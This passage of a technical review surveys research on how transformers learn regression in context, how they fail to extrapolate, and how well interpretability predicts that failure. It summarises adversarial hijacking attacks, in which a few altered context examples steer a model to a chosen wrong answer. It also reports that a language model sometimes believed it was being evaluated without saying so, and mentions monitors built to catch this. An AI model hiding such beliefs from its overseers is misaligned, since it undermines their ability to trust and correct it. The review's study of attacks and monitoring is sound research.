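Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs between training and testing but kept their scale. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, with 40 examples per context. The regression weight vectors were standard Gaussian, but all training inputs lay in one random ten-dimensional subspace. The test inputs came from the orthogonal ten-dimensional subspace or from the whole space.

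OLS handles both familiar and unseen directions once there are as many examples as dimensions. The transformer did well in the training subspace and badly in the unseen directions. When Hill and colleagues mixed the two kinds of direction, the error grew steadily with the unseen part. OLS applied to the familiar part alone made different errors, so the transformer wasn't simply leaving out the unseen part. Even in the training subspace, with plenty of examples, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of OLS.

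The failure in unseen directions counts against the posterior too. The prior covered weight vectors in all 20 dimensions, so ten examples from the unseen subspace determine everything needed for a query there. The failure might still be compatible with the posterior, because nothing in the training data established that labels depend linearly on the unseen directions. The same argument applies to the linear and cubic rules in the toy case. A gradient-type solver could also fail in these directions, because a stored preconditioner fitted to the training subspace may be badly wrong outside it. That explanation doesn't apply to OLS, which has no stored constants.

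Hill and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which the inputs covered all 20 dimensions, while the training tasks lay in a ten-dimensional subspace and the test tasks in the orthogonal one. They describe the results as nearly identical and draw the same conclusion from both experiments. That is right for OLS but not for the posterior, which can only return estimates inside the training subspace, as with the tilted subspaces of Kwon and colleagues. Its error for a w orthogonal to that subspace is therefore at least the whole label variance, so the posterior predicts the transformer's failure on new tasks.

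Another of their results favours the posterior. They trained networks on task subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, again with inputs in all 20. On contexts like those in training, each network's error levelled off after about as many examples as its subspace had dimensions. OLS needs 20 examples in every case because it ignores the restriction on w. The networks evidently used that restriction, as the posterior does.

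In one experiment, Naim and colleagues trained a network on lines with inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The error rose sharply even though the test inputs were no larger in magnitude than those in training, so this kind of failure doesn't depend on large inputs.

The other experiment used functions of ten inputs computed by random ReLU networks, which set negative intermediate values to zero. The networks had no bias terms and the labels had no noise. The transformer's mean squared error was 23% of the labels' mean square on contexts like those in training and 77% when inputs could be three times larger. Multiplying such a network's inputs by three multiplies its output by three, so f(3x) = 3y contains the same information as f(x) = y. The posterior over functions therefore doesn't change, and the relative error of its predictions should stay the same. The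 transformer's relative error rose, so the posterior fails to predict its extrapolation on a problem where OLS was never a candidate explanation.

### A warning sign inside the network

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of trouble in the network's internal state. For each context, they collected the vectors just before the final readout, one per input, and found the directions in which these vectors vary most. The two leading directions were almost the same across training-like contexts, a stable pair they call a spectral signature, but changed from one context to the next when the inputs came from the unseen subspace.

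To turn this into a detector, they measured how closely each context's two leading directions matched the usual pair and defined a region that should hold 95% of ordinary contexts. About 94% of new contexts from the training subspace fell inside this region, compared with 19% from the unseen subspace. A network trained on all 20 dimensions showed the signature in both subspaces. Errors also tended to be lower on contexts with a clearer signature.

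Users could identify contexts where neither OLS nor the posterior is likely to be reliable from a signature of this kind. The signature doesn't predict the network's output in those contexts, and it requires access to the network's internal state.

### Contexts built to mislead

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies hijacking attacks, in which an adversary alters a few examples in the context so that the network gives a chosen wrong answer to the query. If two networks run the same procedure, an attack on one should work on the other.

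A layer that takes one gradient step is easy to attack because its prediction is linear in every label. Suppose it has 40 examples and a step size of 1, its prediction is 2, and the attacker wants 10. If one example's dot product with the query is 4, raising that example's label by 80 raises the prediction by 80 × 4/40 = 8. Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker can always get the prediction they want from a trained layer of linear attention by altering one example. When they used attacks computed from the one-step formula on standard transformers, the predictions got worse but didn't move to the chosen value. This is good evidence that the transformers don't take a single gradient step.

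The transformers seem to have weaknesses that OLS lacks. Some of them made predictions similar to those of OLS on contexts designed to cause errors in OLS, but their predictions differed from OLS's much more on contexts designed to cause errors in a transformer. The difference grew as the targeted wrong prediction moved further from the correct answer.

Strictly, these contexts don't test the posterior, because it is undefined for them. Training was noiseless, and no weight vector fits both the 37 or so untouched examples and the altered ones. If one assumes a small noise level, the same for all labels, the posterior becomes practically the same as OLS and also fails.

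Anwar and colleagues also attacked transformers that differed only in their random starting parameters and training samples. Attacks transferred well between networks with three or six layers but increasingly badly between larger ones, even though these did equally well on ordinary contexts. Networks with the same architecture and training prior can therefore give different answers to the same off-prior context, and no description that depends only on the prior and the architecture can predict both. This directly supports the weak thesis, but an attack is designed to exploit one network's peculiarities, and the networks might agree much better on off-prior contexts chosen without such a search.

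### Which failures refute which description

Several of these papers present their results as evidence against OLS or gradient descent. The table shows how the same results bear on the posterior. "Textbook solver" means OLS or an iterative solver whose step sizes don't depend on the labels.

| Failure | Source | Against a textbook solver? | Against the posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error floor on ordinary noiseless contexts | Liu and colleagues, Hill and colleagues | Yes, as an exact description | Yes, as an exact description |
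| Gaussian tasks, targets ten times larger | Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Coefficients beyond a bounded training range | Naim and colleagues | Yes | No, it saturates too |
| Small inputs and coefficients after training on a wide range | Naim and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks outside the training subspace | Hill and colleagues | Yes | No, it fails too |
| Inputs outside the training subspace or interval | Hill and colleagues, Naim and colleagues | Yes for OLS, less clearly for a solver with stored constants | Yes, assuming that the linear rule holds there |
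| Larger inputs to random ReLU functions | Naim and colleagues | Not tested | Yes |
| Altered examples | Anwar and colleagues | Yes | Undefined without noise |
| Attacks that work on one trained network but not another | Anwar and colleagues | Yes, if all the networks are supposed to run the same solver | Yes |

The two failures that don't count against the posterior both involve tasks that the prior rules out. To test which description predicts better, researchers should therefore avoid bounded priors, or at least compute the posterior's prediction before counting a failure against it. This is why the experiment with Gaussian tasks and larger targets is more informative than the one with bounded coefficients, although error rises steeply in both.

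### No algorithm, or one with a limited range?

One reading of these results is that standard transformers never learned an algorithm. Hill and colleagues think that regression rules such as OLS and gradient descent, at least, can't explain how the networks generalise. The attention-free network of Naim and colleagues lends this reading some support. It only averages encoded examples and passes the result through MLPs, yet it shows the same near-perfect training accuracy and the same collapse. A flexible function fitted to the training range would behave this way without carrying out any recognisable procedure.

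The other reading is that the networks learned an algorithm but implemented it in a way that works only over a limited range. Approximate multiplication would have this effect, since each step of the solver would be nearly right for ordinary values and increasingly wrong for larger ones. The errors just outside the training range fit this reading. At σ = 2, Naim and colleagues' transformer left about 2% of the label variance unexplained, whereas clipping the coefficients would have left about 12%. Garg and colleagues' transformer had an even smaller error on tripled tasks. Fu and colleagues also observed Newton-like progress from layer to layer, which would be hard to explain if the network had learned no algorithm.

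In theory, transformers can implement the algorithm closely. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression to any desired precision. With final normalisation, the output is bounded, so the approximation can't hold for labels of every size, but it can be very accurate for labels up to some limit.

The implementation may also differ greatly from the textbook version. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a small transformer trained to reproduce least-squares estimates sometimes computed them mainly through layer normalisation. Normalisation can therefore help compute the estimate as well as limit the output. The paper also reports another mechanism that improved the fit, and leaves queries from outside the training distribution for later work.

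The poor transfer of attacks between training runs is compatible with both readings. Two networks could run different algorithms, or the same one with different approximation errors, and in the second case an attack would exploit the errors specific to its target. Anwar and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish these possibilities. They also found that further training on altered contexts makes transformers much harder to hijack, even when an attack alters more examples than were altered in training. OLS has no such protection, so the procedure these networks run depends on the contexts they trained on.

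An algorithm with a limited range is useful to the strong thesis only if we can predict where the range ends. Otherwise any failure can count as outside it, much as a defender of the Bayesian view can always propose another prior. We can calculate the fixed bound on the output from the parameters, but the network without that bound fails at the same scales. A better test would measure how accurately a network's layers multiply values of different sizes and use this to predict the label scale at which the error should start to rise, before trying larger labels. None of these studies includes such a prediction.

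## How often the mechanism is known well enough to predict from

To predict where a network's algorithm stops working, researchers need to know how the network carries it out. Their evidence ranges from a proof that suitable weights exist to a direct reading of a trained network's weights, and some of it is much more useful than the rest for predicting what the network does in off-prior contexts.

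### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The table lists the main kinds of evidence that a trained network runs a given algorithm, ordered roughly from the weakest to the strongest basis for predicting extrapolation.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A construction | Some weights make the architecture run the algorithm | Training may never find those weights |
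| A probe | A layer's internal state contains a certain quantity | Later layers may ignore it, and several algorithms may compute it |
| Matching outputs on ordinary contexts | The network and the algorithm agree there | Other procedures agree there too |
| A proof about training | Training reaches the algorithm under the proof's assumptions | The real network may break an assumption |
| A causal intervention | Changing a component changes the output as expected | The component may do something else on other contexts |
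| Matching weights | The network computes nearly the same function as the algorithm | Small differences can grow outside the training range |
| A correct prediction made before an off-prior test | The description holds for that shift | It may fail for another shift, or a rival description may imply the same result |

The value of a proof about training depends on how closely the real network resembles the one in the proof. The single-layer linear attention networks that researchers train are almost exactly the ones the theorems cover, but for a 12-layer softmax transformer, researchers can use the same theorems only as hints about what to look for.

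Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that a network uses a quantity. Gibson and colleagues showed this for their task vector by moving it between Markov sequences. But an intervention on familiar data can be consistent with two interpretations of a component. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article might detect doctors or men. Switching it off has the same effect on the training data either way, so only a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job can distinguish the two interpretations.

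Matching a network's weights to an algorithm rules out most alternatives, but the match is never perfect. Suppose a network takes five gradient steps with step size 0.50, and a researcher reads the step size from its weights as 0.51. On training contexts with curvature 1, the network leaves 3.1% of the error and the researcher's version leaves 2.8%, so the two are hard to tell apart. At curvature 5, the network makes the error 7.6 times as large, while the researcher's version makes it 8.9 times as large. The researcher would correctly predict a severe failure but overestimate its size by 18%. With Newton's iteration, the same misreading would matter far more, because each iteration squares the remaining fraction.

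A successful prediction is most informative when rival descriptions imply different results. For the single attention layer with doubled inputs, one gradient step implied an error of five times the label variance, while the posterior implied no error. Predicting only that error will rise somewhere outside the training range would have been nearly useless by comparison, because almost every description of a network implies that.

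Lee and colleagues propose that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They apply these standards to four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders (which re-express a layer's activity as a combination of learned features). They conclude that no family meets all three standards, and that reading attention patterns meets none.

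### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

One of the most direct tests of prediction from internals nevertheless based its forecasts on attention patterns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In training, the valid strings were properly nested, like "(())", and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore reach perfect training accuracy by checking the nesting or just by counting, and the labels didn't favor either rule. The test strings, such as ")(", had probability zero in training. They have equal numbers but bad nesting, so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

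Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each combination of depth (one to three layers), attention heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (three levels), varying the starting weights and the order of the data. All the networks labelled at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but about 24% accepted every test string, as the counting rule does, while about 10% rejected at least nine in ten. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could move the share of rejected test strings by more than 90 percentage points. This further supports the weak thesis, since nobody could have predicted from the training distribution which rule a particular network would follow.

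Another 18 networks accepted a test string if and only if it began with an opening parenthesis, a rule that nobody had built into the task. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished networks suppress it only on ordinary strings. If so, someone could correctly describe how these networks handle ordinary strings and still predict the wrong behaviour on new ones, which is a problem for the strong thesis.

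To predict which rule a network would apply, Li and colleagues looked at how strongly each attention head attends from the end of a string to each earlier position. A position violates nesting if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. They called a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated violating positions from the others on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both. They reasoned that a network with such a head keeps track of nesting and should apply the nesting rule to test strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most test strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most test strings had no hierarchical head.

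They then made forecasts for networks held out of the fitting. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecast based on | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
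| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For combinations of depth and weight decay that were in the fitting data, a forecaster did best by ignoring the internals and looking up how similar networks had behaved. The internals helped only for combinations missing from that data, where the settings alone were hardly better than guessing. Even there, understanding what a head tracks added little accuracy, because the general statistics did as well as the heads that Li and colleagues had chosen for their meaning.

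Li and colleagues also tested whether the hierarchical heads cause the behaviour they predict, by forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly. Some heads always attend more to violating positions, and networks with these heads became worse at rejecting the test strings. Other heads do so only when the string also ends on a violating position. Networks whose heads behaved this way on the test strings became better at rejecting them, even though such heads are a sign of the nesting rule. A component can therefore predict a rule while making the network less likely to follow it. The actual forecasts classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings. With that grouping the conflict is weaker, as flattening the attention tended to reduce rejections for both types.

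The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and test strings were weakly correlated. The lack of an effect on training data is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant on other data.

A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gave the right answer. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to the main auxiliary. Of the networks with such a head, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of all the networks that favoured this rule had such a head.

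Since 59 networks had the head, these figures imply that about 53 of the 79 favoured the main-clause rule. Always guessing that rule would be right 67% of the time, only slightly less often than the forecast, which was right about 72% of the time. Removing the heads left behaviour almost unchanged.

This method also depends on knowing the candidate rules beforehand and having many comparable networks to learn from. It chooses between two rules that the researchers wrote down, whereas a regression network could return any number on off-prior inputs.

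### Checking whether a known mechanism is still running

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the internals of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reveal when its answers are wrong. In one of the five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that language models do this by checking the price against each limit and combining the results. In another task, the model must supply the missing name in a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which it does by working out which position in the text holds the right name. Researchers know only part of the mechanisms for the other three tasks, which test factual recall, multiple-choice knowledge and instruction following.

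For each task, Huang and colleagues located the part of the model's internal state that holds an intermediate result, such as the outcome of one price comparison. To find it, they copied candidate parts of the state from one input to another and checked that the answer changed as the proposed mechanism implies. Then they altered the inputs in ways that keep the correct procedure the same but make the model less accurate, such as writing prices in another currency, adding typos or changing the language.

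Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies the intermediate result from the altered input into several ordinary inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the model computed the result properly, the answers to those inputs should change in the expected way. The more often they do, the more likely the model's answer to the altered input is to be correct. The table compares this method with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the last position in the prompt. The scores are again AUROC values, here for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

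| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Missing name, another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction following, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

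Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Its lead was largest for the two tasks with well-understood mechanisms and small for multiple choice and the reworded instructions, which supports the idea that its advantage comes from knowing the mechanism. But the details of scoring also matter. On the currency change, the method reached 0.86 when Huang and colleagues extracted the actual answer from the model's output, but 0.62, no better than the baselines, when they scored the first few output tokens.

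These results are the best evidence here that knowledge of a language model's mechanism remains useful after a shift. But the method doesn't forecast extrapolation, because it needs the model's internal state while the model processes the new input, whereas Li and colleagues made their forecasts using ordinary inputs alone. The method can flag an answer as probably wrong, much like the spectral signature of Hill and colleagues, but it doesn't predict which changes will cause errors or what the wrong answer will be.

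Li and colleagues also mention a case closer to a real forecast. Gurnee and co-authors (2026) studied how a model performs a counting task and inspected its attention patterns. From that mechanism, they predicted one specific weakness and devised a "visual illusion" that should make the model fail. The model failed as predicted.

### Do language models learn in context by gradient descent?

None of these tasks is in-context learning in the sense of fitting a new rule to examples. The best-known proposal for how large models do that is that they run gradient descent. Dai and colleagues (2023) make the strongest version of this claim, that a language model given examples in its prompt behaves as if it had been fine-tuned on them.

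Their argument starts from linear attention. Let q be the query vector, and let kᵢ and vᵢ be the key and value vectors of example i. If W₀q is the output without examples, the output with them is

W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q.

In a linear attention layer, the examples have the same effect as adding Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ to the weight matrix, where vᵢ are the values and kᵢ the keys. A gradient step on a linear layer adds a sum of the same form, Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is an input and eᵢ is an error signal that specifies how the layer's output should change. This similarity holds for every linear attention layer, whatever it computes, so it doesn't show that a layer performs gradient descent on a useful loss. For that, the layer's values must also act as error signals for that loss.

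*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes Dai and colleagues' claim from the one von Oswald and colleagues studied. In the small regression models, attention takes a gradient step on the weights w of a linear function that exists only in the network's activations. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the transformer's own parameters, which is a far more complicated calculation, and evidence for either claim gives little support to the other.

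Dai and colleagues supported their claim by comparing how a model's attention outputs changed when it received examples in the prompt with how they changed when it was fine-tuned on those examples. The cosine similarity should be close to 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Deutch and colleagues found that the original measure can score unrelated changes well above 0, because it rescales the outputs before subtracting the starting value. They show that two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the starting vector, score 0.25. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model they tested, the original measure averaged 0.19 over six datasets, and a version without the rescaling averaged 0.10.

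They also ran the comparison on transformers with random weights, which can't learn in context. Over the five datasets for which they report both, the similarity of attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models. An untrained network with the trained model's embeddings and normalisation layers scored 0.12. So the similarity in attention outputs isn't evidence of an ability learned in training. Their corrected measure for attention patterns is less damaging to Dai and colleagues, since it averaged 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, though the difference comes mainly from two datasets.

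In-context learning also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in how information moves between layers. When a transformer reads examples, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas a fine-tuning update to a layer depends on gradients passed back through all the later layers. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns. Both values are still low, and Deutch and colleagues can't rule out side effects such as the variant's much larger gradients.

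*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) compared LLaMA-7B's outputs under in-context learning and fine-tuning. The model was given between one and eight examples from four text classification datasets in its prompt. Copies of it were fine-tuned on the same examples, then tested without any in the prompt. Some copies updated all the parameters, others only the value matrix of one layer. The ten most probable next tokens and their probabilities differed clearly between the two ways of learning, and in-context learning was usually more accurate. On the news dataset, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

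Shen and colleagues also cite sensitivity to the order of the examples as an argument against gradient descent. A gradient step on the whole set of examples uses their average gradient, so order can't matter, but language models often change their answers when someone reorders the prompt. Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter if gradient descent processes the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' version. Shen and colleagues did test variants of gradient descent that depend on order, but LLaMA-7B's in-context predictions varied much more than the predictions of those variants across ten orderings of eight examples.

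The argument from order also counts against the posterior, since reordering independent examples wouldn't change a Bayesian's answer. A defender of the posterior could reply that order carries information in ordinary text, but would then have to specify a prior in which it does.

They also argue that in a model with LLaMA's dimensions, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, while LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weaker evidence, because rotating the coordinates of the internal state turns a sparse matrix into a dense one that has the same effect. It does show that nobody has found the construction in its original form in LLaMA's weights.

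Together, the two studies make it unlikely that in-context learning in these models amounts to fine-tuning on the examples. Some part of a language model could still run gradient descent on a small internal model when given a regression-like task, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every subset of parameters for such a model. They suggest that the language model may instead recognise the task from the examples and use what it has already learned, which resembles the recall that dMMSE describes in small networks.

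Neither study tested extrapolation. Comparing a learned algorithm's predictions with the Bayes posterior's would also be hard for language models, because without a known training prior, nobody can compute the exact posterior or say with confidence which prompts are off-prior.

### The prospects for full accounts of large models

Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer make a complete account of a model's mechanisms their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe, with measurable tests of progress.

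Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to break networks into interpretable components and explain how these interact to produce behaviour. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed focus partly because a complete account has proven difficult, and partly because developers need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, whose written reasoning may reveal less and less of what happens inside them.

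Methods that translate internal activity into ordinary language have progressed faster. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal state in words and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions helped reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

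Such a description has the same limitation for predicting extrapolation as the method of Huang and colleagues, because it applies to a state the model has already reached. A monitor might show that a model is fitting a line to the examples in its prompt, but to predict the answer when the labels are ten times larger, a researcher would also need to know how the model fits the line and how accurately its layers multiply.

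Other researchers still think that full understanding is achievable. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends this goal and cites progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce a network's behaviour. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further, arguing that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many had given up on interpreting neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent disorder to flaws in early architectures and weak tools, but presents the view as a working hypothesis.

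Two later studies offer some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. A single neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

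Readable neurons would make an algorithm easier to find, but a list of neuron descriptions doesn't specify the algorithm. In the earlier example, an MLP approximates x² with straight-line segments. Someone could correctly describe each neuron as active above a certain value of x and still not notice that the approximation fails for large x. To predict that failure, they would need to know the exact slopes and that later layers use the output as x².

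### The cases side by side

Only six of the fourteen cases below include a prediction about extrapolation that follows from a specified algorithm. In the four that concern linear attention, the algorithm predicted extrapolation well, though it was less precise for deeper stacks, and in one case the support is a proof alone. The predictions failed in both cases that concern standard softmax transformers. An entry of "yes" means that the prediction follows from a description of the algorithm that was not adjusted to fit the off-prior results, even if the researchers did not state the prediction beforehand.

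| System | Evidence for the mechanism | Prediction first? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of linear attention (von Oswald and colleagues) | Construction, proofs about training, matching outputs and weights | Yes | Correct on rescaled tasks and inputs, including a large failure |
| One linear layer applied twice (von Oswald and colleagues) | Matching outputs and weights | Yes | GD++ had nearly the same loss on rescaled data |
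| Deeper stacks of linear attention (von Oswald and colleagues) | Matching outputs, with constants tuned for each layer | Yes | Looser match far from the training range, partly due to clipping |
| Linear attention taught to write out gradient steps (Huang, Wang and Lee) | Construction, proof about training, pattern in the weights | Yes, as a theorem | Proved accurate for a range of input covariances set by the step size |
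| Linear attention that completes matrices (Lutz and colleagues) | Update rule extracted from the weights | No | No test far outside the training distribution |
| Softmax transformers on least squares (Fu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) | Newton-like progress from layer to layer | Yes, from a property of all textbook solvers | Wrong by a factor of a million for labels ten times larger |
| Softmax transformers under attack (Anwar and colleagues) | Proposed resemblance to one gradient step | Yes | Attacks computed from that step did not produce the chosen answers |
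| Regression transformers trained on many tasks (Raventós and colleagues) | Matching outputs | No, the tests on new tasks helped select the description | Ridge regression fitted well above the task threshold |
| Markov chain transformers (Gibson and colleagues) | Circuits confirmed by interventions | Not from the type of circuit alone | The same steps could recall or generalise, depending on the decoder |
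| Transformers on Poisson counts (Cannella and colleagues) | Training prior and a symmetry of the architecture, with no algorithm | Yes | Output on longer contexts was close to the fractional posterior |
| Parentheses transformers (Li and colleagues) | Attention patterns across many networks | Yes, for held-out networks | AUROC of 0.85, or 0.73 for unseen settings |
| Question-forming transformers (Li and colleagues) | Attention patterns across many networks | Yes, for held-out networks | AUROC of 0.76 |
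| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks (Huang and colleagues) | Causal interventions | Only whether an answer was correct, using the model's state on the new input | Best method for eight of ten changes |
| Language models as gradient descent (Shen and colleagues, Deutch and colleagues) | Similar algebra and low similarity scores | No | Clear differences from fine-tuning on ordinary data, extrapolation not tested |
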